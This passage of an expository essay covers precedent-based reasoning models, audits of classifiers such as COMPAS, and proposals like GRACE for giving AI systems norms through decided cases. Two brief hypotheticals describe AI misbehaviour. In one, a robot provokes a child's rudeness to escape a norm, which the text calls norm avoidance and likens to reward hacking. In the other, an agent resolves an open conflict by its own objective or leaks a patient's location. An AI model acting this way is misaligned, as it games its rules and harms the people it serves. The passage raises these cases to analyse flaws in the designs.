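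Exclusion gives the right answer in both situations. When it is hot and raining, we exclude the separate defaults for heat and for rain and use a weaker default for the combination. We then rank the default for three days without a run above the combined default but below each of the separate ones. However, a combined default can hide a defect in one of its parts, as Prakken illustrates with witnesses. If two witnesses agree and one turns out to be unreliable, excluding the default for his testimony alone does not remove him from the default for the pair. Prakken's solution is to test each reason separately, combine those that survive and only then weigh the two sides. This keeps unreliable witnesses out, but we still have to assign a strength to every combination.

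A larger difficulty is that the reason model cannot learn exclusions from cases. If the runner goes out on the hot, wet day because she has not run for three days, the model records that the three-day gap outweighed the heat, which contradicts her earlier decision. Each case would also have to record which factors the decision-maker excluded and why. Precedent could limit these exclusions, for example through a rule that a fact cannot exclude a reason if the fact was already present when an earlier court relied on that reason. The childminder then could not claim on Tuesday that school nights exclude homework, because Monday was a school night too. But any new fact would pass this test, even one that strengthens the winner's case, so a court could escape almost any precedent by declaring that something new excludes the reason it relied on. To prevent that, someone would have to list in advance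 which facts can exclude which reasons, and the particularist would again doubt that such a list could ever be finished.

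## Checking decisions and data against precedent

When the reason model wrongly requires the runner to stay at home on a hot, wet day, she can trace the mistake to her decision on the hot, dry day and to the listing of rain as a factor against running. She can dispute either. This makes the models attractive to anyone who has to audit decisions, whether a person or a machine made them.

### The proof behind a forced decision

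Suppose the father asks why the childminder let his child watch television on Tuesday, a school night. The childminder can give a complete proof by citing Monday's decision and pointing out that its reason, the homework, holds again and that there is no new factor for refusing on Tuesday. The father can check this proof by comparing two short lists of factors, even if he thinks homework matters very little and doesn't know how the childminder found the precedent.

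Liu and colleagues relate such proofs to the study of classifiers, which are functions that sort cases into categories. In their logic, a weak abductive explanation of an outcome is a list of present and absent factors that is true of the case and guarantees the outcome. They prove that every precedent in a consistent case base supplies one, which is in effect the test for a forced outcome written as a rule. Monday's decision gives

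f1 ∧ ¬g2 → allow,

where ¬ means "not". A child who has done the homework and has not been rude may watch television, whatever else is true. Unlike the default rule {f1} → allow, this rule has no exceptions while the precedent stands, because it already mentions the only factor that could defeat it.

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of facts whose reversal would change the outcome. Tuesday's permission has two such explanations, because Monday's decision would have left the outcome open if the child had either not done the homework or been rude. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours contrastive explanations, arguing that people want to know why one outcome prevailed over another and do not learn this from a list of similar cases.

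Checking a proof takes at most one comparison per factor, or 26 for a trade secret case described with CATO's factors. Finding the proof requires searching the case base, which takes at most 5,200 comparisons for 200 precedents. If the decision depends on intermediate factors, each step must be checked separately.

Proving that an outcome is open takes a longer proof, because one must distinguish every precedent. Proving that a case base settles every possible case is harder still, since CATO's factors alone allow 67 million combinations. For such questions van Woerkom uses Z3, a general-purpose solver that searches for a situation satisfying a logical formula. Z3 can handle his largest case base, which has 99,988 cases and 12 features and produces a formula of about 1.2 million elementary comparisons.

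A valid proof can still support a bad decision if the factors were identified incorrectly, if the precedent has been overruled or if it was not worth following. Whenever precedents conflict, as the two parents' decisions did, an equally valid proof exists for the other side. An auditor therefore has to check both the proof and the consistency of the case base.

### Treating records as precedents

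The same comparisons work on records that weren't meant as precedents. A data set for training a classifier typically lists the features of each person or thing together with an outcome, such as whether a customer left. Like Peters and colleagues, we can treat each record as a precedent and each feature as a dimension. The result model suits these records because they don't give reasons for their outcomes.

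Someone also has to decide which outcome the higher values of each feature favour. Van Woerkom compares two ways to estimate this, correlating each feature with the outcome separately and fitting all the features together with logistic regression. A record counts as consistent if no other record forces the opposite outcome for it. The table gives the share of consistent records under each method.

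| Data set | Records | Consistent (correlation) | Consistent (regression) | Landmarks (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% | 6,009 |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% | 90 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% | 23 |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 18 |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 462 |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 88 |

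The last column counts landmark cases, those whose outcomes the rest of the case base does not force. Van Woerkom proves that the landmarks alone force every outcome that the whole case base forces. An auditor can therefore find out which outcomes the 8,124 mushroom records force by reading only 23 of them.

The number of landmarks also helps in interpreting the percentages. When regression replaced correlation, the consistency of the customer data rose from 59.2% to 95.6%, which van Woerkom takes as a sign that regression is the better method. But the number of landmarks rose too, from 1,259 to 6,009, or 86% of the records. With so many landmarks, few records force the outcome of any other, and records can conflict only if they can be compared. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the precedents constraining fewer outcomes.

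The welfare data have a different problem, which is that distance has no fixed direction. The imaginary benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital, and the hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient but far away if the spouse is an out-patient. The two methods gave distance coefficients of 0.001 and −0.01, so its estimated direction was almost arbitrary. The methods disagreed on the sign of no other feature, yet consistency was 71.1% with one and 48.5% with the other. When van Woerkom removed the three features that had no fixed direction and relabelled the records to match, consistency rose to 100%. A low score can therefore mean that the model does not suit the data, even when the outcomes came from applying a clear rule without error.

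### Reoffending and risk scores

The reoffending records come from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica published them in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The outcome in each record is whether the person committed a new offence within two years. Only 473 of the 5,873 records are consistent.

Two landmarks account for much of the conflict. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. By *a fortiori* reasoning, nobody whose record suggests lower risk on every feature should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who was charged with a misdemeanour and did reoffend. Her record conflicts with those of 2,296 people who did not reoffend.

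Van Woerkom does not conclude that the records are wrong. Reoffending is something people do, not a decision that someone makes about them, and a woman who reoffends sets no precedent for anyone else. We would expect consistency from a person or program that assesses risk. To test this, he kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule that other researchers had extracted from the data. It predicts reoffending for anyone who

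- is aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The resulting 907 records are necessarily fully consistent, because under this rule being younger or having more prior offences never lowers the predicted risk. Only six are landmarks, and two of these, a 21-year-old with one prior offence and a 24-year-old with three, predict no reoffending. Together they force that prediction for exactly the people for whom the rule makes it, so someone who had never seen the rule could recover that half of it from these two records.

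Real risk scores are harder to audit. The developers of COMPAS have said that it uses regression, and van Woerkom proves that a large family of regression models always gives consistent scores. These models calculate

score = m(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ),

where the x's are features, the β's are fixed weights and m is a function that never reverses direction. If one person is at least as risky as another on every feature, each term in the sum is at least as large, and so the score cannot point to a lower risk. But when van Woerkom tested the raw COMPAS scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court, the consistency of each was 0%.

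The developers may still have described their program correctly. The public data lack some of its inputs, such as a measure of drug problems, and van Woerkom thinks this is the most likely cause of the inconsistency. Two people may look wrongly ranked only because the feature that separates them is missing from the data. A single reversed comparison is also enough to make a record inconsistent. An auditor could use the consistency measure to refute a claim that a program is a regression model, but would need all the inputs and the right direction for each.

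A second test avoided most of this difficulty. COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on risk scores that the data do contain. The recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with scores rounded to a ten-point scale. This increase should be impossible, because rounding makes more people comparable, which can add conflicts but not remove them.

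The cause was the rounding. COMPAS ranks each raw score against a sample of people called a norm group, and it had used more than one. One person's raw score of 0.14 became a 7 while another's lower score of 0.11 became an 8. Van Woerkom reconstructed three norm groups for the general reoffending score. His algorithm had no information about sex, yet some of the reconstructed groups were more than 99.5% male, so the company probably ranked men separately. Many studies, including ProPublica's, had compared the ten-point scores as if they were all on one scale. This result is the best evidence that consistency checks can find something other analysts have missed.

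Van Woerkom also suggests that consistency with precedent could be a concrete definition of fairness. This definition captures the idea that nobody should fare worse than someone with a weaker case. But which case is weaker depends on the estimated directions, and these can be badly wrong. In the Florida data, the correlation method ranked white people as the group least likely to reoffend and Asian people a little over halfway up, although the recorded rates were 40% for white people and 28% for Asian people. Asian people made up only 0.4% of the records, which forces their correlation close to zero. Accurate estimates don't guarantee fairness either. If a court always treats one group more harshly, the estimate will make belonging to that group a reason for harshness, so the court can be perfectly consistent with precedent and still be unfair.

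### Explaining a prediction by citing precedents

Precedents can also help to explain the output of a classifier whose workings nobody can inspect. Explaining an output means taking it as given and looking for past records that support it, whereas testing can show that the output is wrong, as when past records force one outcome and the classifier gives the other.

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, developed such a method. It requires the classifier's training data, the direction of each feature and the ability to observe outputs. The explanation takes the form of an argument in the style of HYPO, between a defender of the output and a critic. Their trade secret example has the same two precedents as that of Liu and colleagues, and the output to be explained is a win for the plaintiff in a new dispute:

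| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | Deception, security measures | Obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Plaintiff |
| Second precedent | Bribery | Obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Defendant |
| New dispute | Bribery, security measures | Reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Plaintiff |

The defender cites the first precedent. The critic can point out that, unlike the precedent, the new dispute involves no deception and its product can be reverse engineered. The defender might reply that bribery is also an improper means, and that the information in the precedent was available in another way. The critic can instead cite the second precedent, where the defendant won despite bribery. The defender then has to show that the first precedent, once adjusted for the differences already answered, would force a win for the plaintiff. An explanation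 is a strategy that lets the defender answer every objection. If the cited precedent has no relevant differences from the new case, it forces the outcome, and the explanation reduces to the kind of proof the childminder gave.

The method does not specify which differences in one feature another can compensate for. Van Woerkom notes that Prakken and Ratsma allowed all such compensation in their experiments. This lets a defender uphold any precedent that can be cited, and a precedent can be cited if it has the predicted outcome and shares one supporting feature with the new case. With these rules, the method can defend a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. A successful defence means little until experts in the subject decide which compensations are acceptable.

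Too many records also tied as the best precedent to cite, with averages of 82, 76 and 106 on three data sets. Van Woerkom reduced these averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6 by preferring records that are worse matches on the fewest features and, among those, records that match exactly on the most.

### Justifying an output without knowing its cause

The main objection to such explanations is that they may be unrelated to how the classifier works. Prakken and Ratsma accept this. They say their method shows the assumptions under which one could justify an output, but cannot show how the classifier reached it.

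Suppose a program refuses television every Thursday, whatever the child has done. One Wednesday, the childminder refused television because the child had been rude, even though the homework was done. On a later Thursday, the child has again done the homework but been rude. The childminder's decision forces a refusal, and the proof of this is valid, but the program would have refused even if the child had been polite.

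One reply is that judges are expected to justify their decisions, not to describe the psychology behind them. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, describe a common distinction in legal theory between discovery, which is how a judge reaches a conclusion, and the justification the judge then gives. They argue that describing the discovery cannot replace giving the justification. Much of discovery is unconscious, and some of it is wrong turns that don't affect whether the decision was right. A causal explanation of a judgment might mention the judge's politics or religion, but the losing party is entitled to legal reasons.

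This is a good reply when someone wants to know whether a particular outcome was correct. If precedent forced Thursday's refusal, the child has no complaint about that evening. The reply is less convincing when precedent leaves the outcome open, because the program's actual reason may then be all that decided it. It also doesn't help someone predict what the program will do next week.

Rotolo and Sartor point out that the need to give a convincing justification can lead judges to abandon a conclusion they cannot defend. An explanation constructed after a classifier has produced its output has no such effect, unless people agree to reject outputs they cannot justify.

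Testing many outputs would expose the Thursday program more reliably than explaining a single output. Eventually a test case will involve a polite child who has done the homework, and it will fall on a Thursday. The program will then refuse, although Monday's decision forces permission. Such a test shows only that something is wrong, so someone still has to look inside the program to find out what.

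The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models can mislead, and that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can interpret. A program that decides by comparing cases with precedents meets this requirement, because it justifies each decision with the same comparison that produced it. According to van Woerkom, the Dutch police already use a system based on the result model to help identify fraudulent web shops. Such a program can decide only the cases whose outcomes its precedents force, so people have to supply enough decisions to make it useful and handle the remaining cases themselves.

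## Giving machines norms through decided cases

A machine can follow precedents only if people have already decided enough cases, and some professions have been doing so for decades. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a code of ethics and a Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on particular dilemmas. The computer scientist Bruce McLaren built SIROCCO, an early program for ethical reasoning from cases, around these opinions.

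McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define ethical principles precisely enough to deduce verdicts from them. For example, engineers must put public safety first, but that principle does not settle what to do when a client wants a dangerous defect kept confidential. But experts who explain a decision often link a principle to specific facts of the case. Together, these links define the principle by its examples, which McLaren calls an extensional definition.

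Truth-Teller, an earlier program by McLaren and Ashley, compared two dilemmas about telling the truth and listed the reasons they shared and the reasons that distinguished them. SIROCCO's user describes a new dilemma as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program then retrieves relevant past cases and principles but, like Truth-Teller, does not decide what anyone should do.

McLaren evaluated the programs on these limited tasks. Professional ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons as fairly reasonable, though not as good as those written by graduate students. For SIROCCO, he compared the principles and cases it retrieved with those the board had cited for the same dilemma, and they matched more closely than the results of a general text search. This is a sensible test of relevance, but it does not show that the board was right or that SIROCCO could have reached the same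 decision.

Others are still working with the board's cases. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, which uses large language models to help analyse a dilemma against the engineers' code and precedents. The doctoral dissertation *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026) develops ProEthica into a method meant to transfer to other professions. Like SIROCCO, ProEthica supports people who judge cases.

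### Decisions with reasons in place of a moral code

Canavotto and Horty want precedents to constrain what the machine itself does. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), they propose that people decide particular cases and give reasons, and that the machine use the reason model to derive a ranking from these decisions and reasons. Thölke's thesis *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (2024), which builds on this proposal, describes their two examples, a robot childminder and the choice between possible recipients of a donor organ.

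The proposal to give machines norms through decided cases responds to problems with the two usual methods. Engineers can write rules by hand, which makes the machine's reasoning easy to inspect, but they have to foresee every exception. Or they can train the machine on many examples of human judgement, but then nobody can be sure which norms it has learned or how to justify its decisions. With decided cases, the person deciding each case only has to say which reasons mattered on those facts, and anyone can trace the resulting norms back to these decisions.

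How much work does this leave for the parents? Suppose that the childminder is now a robot and that a parent made Monday's decision. The four household factors can combine in sixteen ways, and under the reason model four well-chosen decisions settle fifteen of them:

| Facts | Parent's decision | Further combinations settled |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, chores, school night | Allow because of the homework | 4 |
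| Homework, chores, rudeness | Refuse because of the rudeness | 8 |
| Chores, school night | Refuse because of the school night | 2 |
| Chores only | Allow because of the chores | 1 |

The only evening left undecided is one on which none of the factors holds. But if the parents later add illness as a reason to refuse, there are sixteen new combinations, and the four decisions leave six of them undecided. The proposal therefore looks practical for a short and stable list of factors, if the parents choose their cases well or happen to meet useful ones early.

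According to Thölke, such a system could also gather cases by observing people or by extracting facts from documents. Observation would save the parents effort, but it usually reveals only the facts and the outcome, so the robot would have to fall back on the result model. The robot also could not tell a considered decision from one that a tired parent would not later defend.

### Learning how much each reason weighs

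Decided cases can also be used to estimate the strength of reasons. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) gives each reason a numerical weight and lets other facts modify it. An amplifier increases a reason's weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter removes it. The machine adds up the weights for and against each option, and the options with the highest total are permissible.

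In their example, a man has promised his mother to eat a piece of cake himself, but his hungry niece would like it. The promise and his own pleasure each count 2 for eating it. The niece's hunger counts 3 and her pleasure 2 for giving it to her, but she stole a toy that day, which counts 3 against rewarding her. Two further facts may change the balance. His mother may release him from the promise, which undercuts it, and the niece may regret the theft, which reduces its weight by 2. With their simplest formula, the totals are:

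| Further facts | Eat the cake | Give it to the niece | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Eat |
| Mother releases him | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Niece regrets the theft | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Both | 2 | 4 | Give |

Modifiers also solve the runner's problem with heat and rain. Suppose heat counts 3 against running and rain counts 2, but rain also reduces the weight of heat by 3. If three days without a run count 2.5 in favour, she stays at home on a hot, dry day and runs on a hot, wet one. If she ran yesterday, she stays at home even on a hot, wet day.

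Alcaraz and colleagues stipulate the weights in the cake example, but a machine would have to learn them. For this they use a genetic algorithm, which starts with ten sets of weights. It scores each set by how many judged cases it decides correctly, then keeps the better sets, recombines parts of others and changes some weights at random. In the experiments it repeated these steps for 100 generations.

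For these tests they generated random networks of reasons and modifiers, used each network to work out the right answers to 500 artificial cases, and then hid the weights from the algorithm. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the other 300. It got about 90% of them right when the network had 50 reasons and modifiers, and more than 80% when it had 100. Errors in the training cases had little effect on accuracy. When each training case had a 40% chance of receiving a random answer, average accuracy was between 90.6% and 94.7%, depending on the formula for combining weights.

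Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that the network's structure accounted for much of this success, so they gave every reason and modifier the same weight. Accuracy was still between 62% and 73%, which means learning the weights had added only about 22 to 28 percentage points. In a real application, someone would have to supply the structure, including which facts are reasons and what modifies them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind advisers' decisions, which could do part of this work.

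The result about errors also doesn't rule out bias. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if everyone who judged the training cases undervalued the same reason, the algorithm would learn to undervalue it too. GenEth, an older system by Michael and Susan Anderson, also learns from cases that experts have judged. It needs consistent cases, but it produces a set of general principles, so a person reading them might notice such a bias.

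In Lamond's terms, learned weights give past decisions theoretical but not practical authority. Each case is evidence of how strong the reasons are, and the algorithm can settle on weights that contradict some cases if those weights fit the rest better. This works well when past judgements may be mistaken, but poorly when the child has been promised that Monday's decision will count on Tuesday.

### Choosing between more than two outcomes

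A machine may have to choose the least bad of several options. It cannot do this if its model simply labels them all "bad", so Thölke's version of the reason model lets both facts and outcomes come in degrees. It also allows precedents to conflict.

His example is a dog shelter that scores applicants on suitability. Maria has a flat of 60 square metres, has kept a cat, earns 800 and works regular hours, and the shelter gives her a score of 10. It justifies this score with two rules. The lower-bound rule gives at least 5 to anyone who does at least as well as a person who has a flat of 50 square metres, has kept a fish, earns 500 and works regular hours. The upper-bound rule gives at most 40 to anyone who does no better than a person who has a flat of 100 square metres, has kept a dog, earns 1,000 and works from home.

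Naomi does better than Maria on all four counts, but both rules apply to her too, so the shelter could give her a 9. To prevent this, Thölke adds *a fortiori* reasoning as a separate requirement, which means Naomi must score more than 10. If a lower-bound rule and an upper-bound rule contradict each other for some applicant, neither forces her score. Where scores would be artificial, as they might be for organ recipients, the outcome can be a place in a ranking instead.

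Thölke also found a problem with Horty's 2020 repair of the dimensional reason model. Suppose the shelter accepted Christian, who had no experience with pets, because he earned at least 1,000. Bella earns between 1,000 and 1,150 and has kept a fish. The shelter can still reject her on the ground that she earns at most 1,150 and has kept nothing more demanding than a cat. This ground did not hold for Christian, who earned more than 1,150. The repair does not rule it out because it covers only grounds that follow from earning at most 1,000, and this one also concerns pet experience. Thölke's own model follows a version of Prakken's in which every rule must address every dimension.

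The thesis is theoretical and leaves automatic collection of cases to future work. Such collection is one aim of AXAIS, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis of the Austrian Institute of Technology. It runs from December 2024 to November 2028, with about €595,000 from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF). According to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, the researchers want to combine large language models with logic and legal reasoning to translate long codes of norms into symbolic form and to acquire complex norms from simple decisions. A German summary by WWTF gives road traffic codes as an example. The project description lists no publications. If the translation works, writing rules will take much less labour, which weakens one objection to them, but exceptions would still be difficult to foresee.

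### A therapy assistant that learns from corrections

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) separates an AI agent's moral reasoning from its pursuit of goals. GRACE's moral module determines which types of action are permissible. The agent then chooses how to act within those limits, and a guard blocks actions that fall outside them.

The moral module identifies the morally relevant facts in what the agent observes and applies a version of Horty's default logic to them. The agent might carry out a type of action, such as "protect this information", in many ways.

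Jahn and colleagues imagine a therapy assistant that starts with two defaults:

- δ1: X is private information → protect X
- δ2: the patient expresses the wish X → follow X

They rank δ2 above δ1. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, which triggers δ1. He has not expressed a wish, and no default concerns harm. The module therefore permits only actions that protect his location, so the assistant cannot report the danger effectively and does nothing.

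A moral adviser, who might be a human overseer, notices this and sends a correction with three parts: what the assistant did, what it should have done, and why. Here the assistant did nothing, although it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module first checks whether reporting was among the actions it had permitted. If so, the fault would lie with the agent or the guard. Since it was not, the module adds a new default and ranks it above every default that was triggered in the case:

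- δ3: harm X is foreseeable → report X, with δ1 < δ3

This works much like a precedent in the reason model. The adviser has judged that foreseeable harm outweighs privacy on these facts, and later decisions must respect that ranking. However, GRACE's theory contains only the defaults and their priorities, so tracing a priority back to the correction that produced it would require a separate record.

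Corrections can also constrain later decisions more than precedents do. Suppose the adviser later corrects a case in which a patient's wish was the only reason against reporting. Both δ1 and δ2 now rank below δ3. If privacy and a wish both weigh against reporting in a new case, GRACE requires the report, because δ3 defeats δ1 and δ2 separately. The reason model would leave the question open, as it did for a child who was rude on a school night. The stricter result may well be better for self-harm, but the adviser never decided a case with both reasons against reporting.

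There is little evidence yet of how well GRACE works in practice. To show that the approach is feasible, Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations by Lisa Dargasz, one for agents that learn by trial and error and one for language models, but they report no measurements from either. They are developing a full implementation and plan to test how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably the agent stays within them, and whether the system can learn from real human overseers.

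### When no decision has settled the matter

In the next version of the story, the patient again writes that he will hurt himself in the park, but this time asks the assistant not to intervene. All three defaults are triggered. The adviser's correction ranked the risk of harm above privacy, but nobody has ranked that risk against the patient's wish. The module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to follow the wish.

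The agent then chooses. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it might estimate how great the risk is and whether an intervention would succeed. These are sensible considerations, but the agent might also consider which option better serves its own objective. The hardest conflict in the example is therefore decided by the part of the system whose reasoning GRACE was designed to keep within moral limits.

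It also seems wrong to treat a missing priority as permission to do either. The reasons may be unranked only because nobody has compared them, in which case we have no grounds for thinking both options are acceptable. A system that distinguished unexamined conflicts from genuine ties could send the unexamined ones to the adviser.

The open conflict also has an odd side effect. Under Horty's definition, δ3 defeats δ1 whenever both are triggered, even if the agent does not act on δ3. So even if the assistant follows the patient's wish and reports nothing, the module no longer requires it to protect his location, and it could give that location to an advertiser.

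When precedents leave a question open, a robot childminder that uses the reason model can detect this and ask a parent. With Thölke's scores, precedents may still narrow the range, as in Naomi's case, where the score must lie between 10 and 40. Learned weights will almost always favour one option, so the machine produces an answer with no warning that it is a guess. If a reason appears in none of the training cases, its weight is only a starting value or the result of random change, but it still counts towards the total.

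Asking a person is the best of these responses when there is time. A child can wait for an answer about television, but a suicidal patient may not be able to wait for a committee. For urgent cases, someone has to decide beforehand what the machine should do when the precedents don't settle the question. That instruction is a hand-written rule, so precedents reduce the need for such rules but don't remove it.

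A machine might also bring about the facts that free it from a norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. Suppose a robot childminder is rewarded for quiet evenings and may refuse television when a child has been rude. It could provoke the child into being rude and then refuse television, which would be consistent with precedent. The reason model constrains what the robot may decide on given facts, so the parents would also need rules about how it may influence those facts.

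### Who may decide cases for a machine

In GRACE the moral adviser has the final say. Jahn and colleagues allow the adviser to be a user, an overseer, an expert committee, a set of principles for the domain, or a mixture of these. If the patient is the adviser, he can correct the assistant for reporting him and so rank his wishes above his safety. An adviser who works for the company that sells the assistant may be tempted to correct whatever costs money. Because the defaults are general, a single correction can affect every patient who uses the same system.

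Horty's justification of precedent, that it lets a group build a shared ranking of reasons, does not fully answer this. It fits two parents who have agreed to respect each other's decisions, but a patient has made no such agreement with the adviser. In court, the parties can at least argue their case and often appeal. Someone subject to a machine's precedents should probably have similar opportunities, including a way to challenge the facts the machine relied on and the ranking it applied.

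Authority could also differ by subject. Thölke points out that parents from different families are unlikely to agree on everything, so pooling their decisions would produce many conflicts. Decisions about television need not be pooled, because each family's decisions can govern its own robot. For serious dangers, a professional board might make decisions that no family can override. The models that rank courts could represent this arrangement, but people would first have to agree on who decides which subjects.

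### Removing a wrong decision

A mistaken ranking survives overruling if later decisions have repeated it, and a robot that stored its decision each evening as a precedent could repeat the mistake thousands of times. Under the reason model, the robot can avoid this by storing only people's decisions as precedents. When a precedent forces an outcome and the robot gives the same reason, its decision adds no new ranking, because every opposing factor was already present in the precedent. Leaving the robot's decisions out of the case base therefore loses no rankings, and when the parents overrule Monday's decision, its effects disappear unless another human decision supports the same ranking. The robot should still keep a separate log so that the parents can find out which evenings the mistake affected.

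GRACE would need more bookkeeping. Its update rule adds priorities, so a correction that reverses an earlier one would rank two defaults above each other, which a strict ordering does not allow. Someone would first have to check whether other corrections also support the earlier priority, and then withdraw it. With learned weights, one can delete the mistaken case and retrain, but this may change any of the weights, including those unrelated to the mistake.

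### Whether moral verdicts should bind at all

Courts have reasons to follow even mistaken precedents, such as keeping the law predictable, but those reasons seem weaker in ethics. If an adviser wrongly decides that a patient's wish outweighs a risk to his life, treating the next patient the same way only repeats the harm.

A partial answer is that the decisions bind the machine but not the people who made them. The robot childminder is then like the lowest court in a hierarchy. It may distinguish Monday's decision but not overrule it, while the parents can still change their minds. Like a human childminder, it does not have to treat the parents' ranking as the truth about morality. The parents can predict and check the robot's decisions, but they must accept that it will sometimes follow an earlier decision that was wrong.

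That trade-off is a good one for television but a much worse one for self-harm. A designer could make it safer by letting precedents require the therapy assistant to call for help but never forbid it from doing so. But patients could then no longer count on confidentiality, and some of those most at risk might stop telling the assistant what they intend to do.

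## Reading factors out of ordinary descriptions

A therapy assistant that must report foreseeable harm has to recognise it in what a patient writes. One patient may say outright that he will hurt himself, while another says only that he has given away his dog and won't need his flat after Friday. Researchers call this step factor ascription, which means deciding which factors are present in a situation described in ordinary language. The reason model takes these factors as given, so its proofs can lead to wrong conclusions if the list of factors is wrong or incomplete.

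### Disputes about which factors are present

Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription*, point out that some cases depend entirely on deciding which factors apply. In *Arco v. Chemcast*, every factor the court accepted favoured the defendant, so the court had nothing to weigh. The dispute was over whether the two products were identical (F18), and the court rejected the plaintiff's claim that they were. In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*, the court held that the information was not reverse-engineerable (F16), given how long the defendant had spent trying to reverse-engineer it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call such decisions ascription precedents, because they guide later courts on how similar products must be to count as identical, or how much effort rules out reverse engineering.

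Sometimes the ordinary meaning of a word is enough. A professional fisherman at sea is plainly pursuing his livelihood. At other times a court has to place the facts on a scale, draw an analogy or balance two scales against each other. In a version of the tax example, whether someone has been abroad long enough depends on how much of his income he earned there. Courts have accepted an absence of 36 months with 60% of income earned abroad, and one of 60 months with 20%, but not one of 48 months with 20%. A new taxpayer has been away for 54 months and earned 20% abroad. Someone who wants to deny the change of domicile can draw a line through the two accepted cases:

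3 × (percentage earned abroad) + 5 × (months abroad) = 360.

The new taxpayer scores 330 and falls short of the threshold. But a court once accepted an absence of only six months from someone who earned all his income abroad, and he also scores 330. If we lower the threshold to 330, the line fits every precedent and the new taxpayer passes. The other side can reply that 100% is too extreme a value for a straight line to apply. The court has to choose between these positions, and its choice may decide the case before it weighs any factors.

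### The old bottleneck

For most of the history of these systems, people read each opinion and marked by hand the sentences that showed a factor. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (2009) describes SMILE, a program with which Ashley and Brüninghaus tried to automate this task. SMILE identified the factors in short summaries of the facts and passed them to IBP, which predicted the outcome. SMILE worked better when the names of companies and people were replaced with their roles in the dispute. Still, such attempts never came close to replacing human readers.

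Factors are hard to identify in ordinary descriptions because the same factor can take many forms. *Popov v. Hayashi* concerned a baseball that Barry Bonds hit for a record home run, and the useful precedents were about foxes, ducks and fish. A program that matches words will not connect those precedents to a dispute about a baseball.

Language models are much better at applying a written definition to unfamiliar wording. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) summarises an early experiment with court opinions on whether police had good grounds to stop drivers they suspected of carrying drugs. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the labelling instructions and dozens of examples, and it suggested which factor, if any, each sentence contained. Experts worked faster with these suggestions, without relying on them completely, and the quality of their labels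 did not suffer.

### Discovering the list itself

Some of the same researchers then asked models to draw up the list of factors. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) used 174 opinions on the same question about drivers. A model first found the part of each opinion that contained the court's analysis and conclusion. On average, the passages it chose contained 97% of the factors in the passages an expert chose. Given only a definition of "factor" and one example from trade secret law, models then read 50 of the opinions in batches of ten and proposed rough factors. Finally, either a person new to the subject or another model merged and refined the proposals.

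Gray and colleagues tested each list by having models label the cases with it and then predicting the outcomes from the labels. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Accuracy would have been misleading because courts found reasonable suspicion in 71% of the cases, so a program that always predicted it would be 71% accurate. The table gives the best score for each combination.

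| List of factors | Who labelled the cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | Expert | 0.66 |
| Experts' list | Model | 0.61 |
| Models' list, refined by a person | Model | 0.56 |
| Models' list, refined by a model | Model | 0.36 |

The test set held only about 35 cases, so the small gaps at the top could be chance. The score also depended on the model. Llama 3 achieved the 0.61, while GPT-4o reached only 0.41 with the same list, and both models are now old. A bigger limitation is that the labels came from judicial opinions, in which judges pick out the facts that support their conclusions. A robot childminder has to find the relevant facts itself, without a written account of the evening.

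Every refined list, including the person's, contained some false factors. One was the officer's training and experience, which courts mention constantly, but which bears on whether to believe the officer and is not a reason to suspect the driver. Llama also proposed a factor the experts had missed, the use of disguise or deception. It came from a case in which a driver had two large boxes wrapped in Christmas paper on his back seat, and an officer said smugglers wrap drugs this way around the holidays. Gray and colleagues think this could be a new factor, or a variety of "suspicious luggage", if other courts have relied on it too. A model can therefore suggest considerations people have overlooked, but someone with legal knowledge still has to decide which are reasons.

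### Factors inside the models

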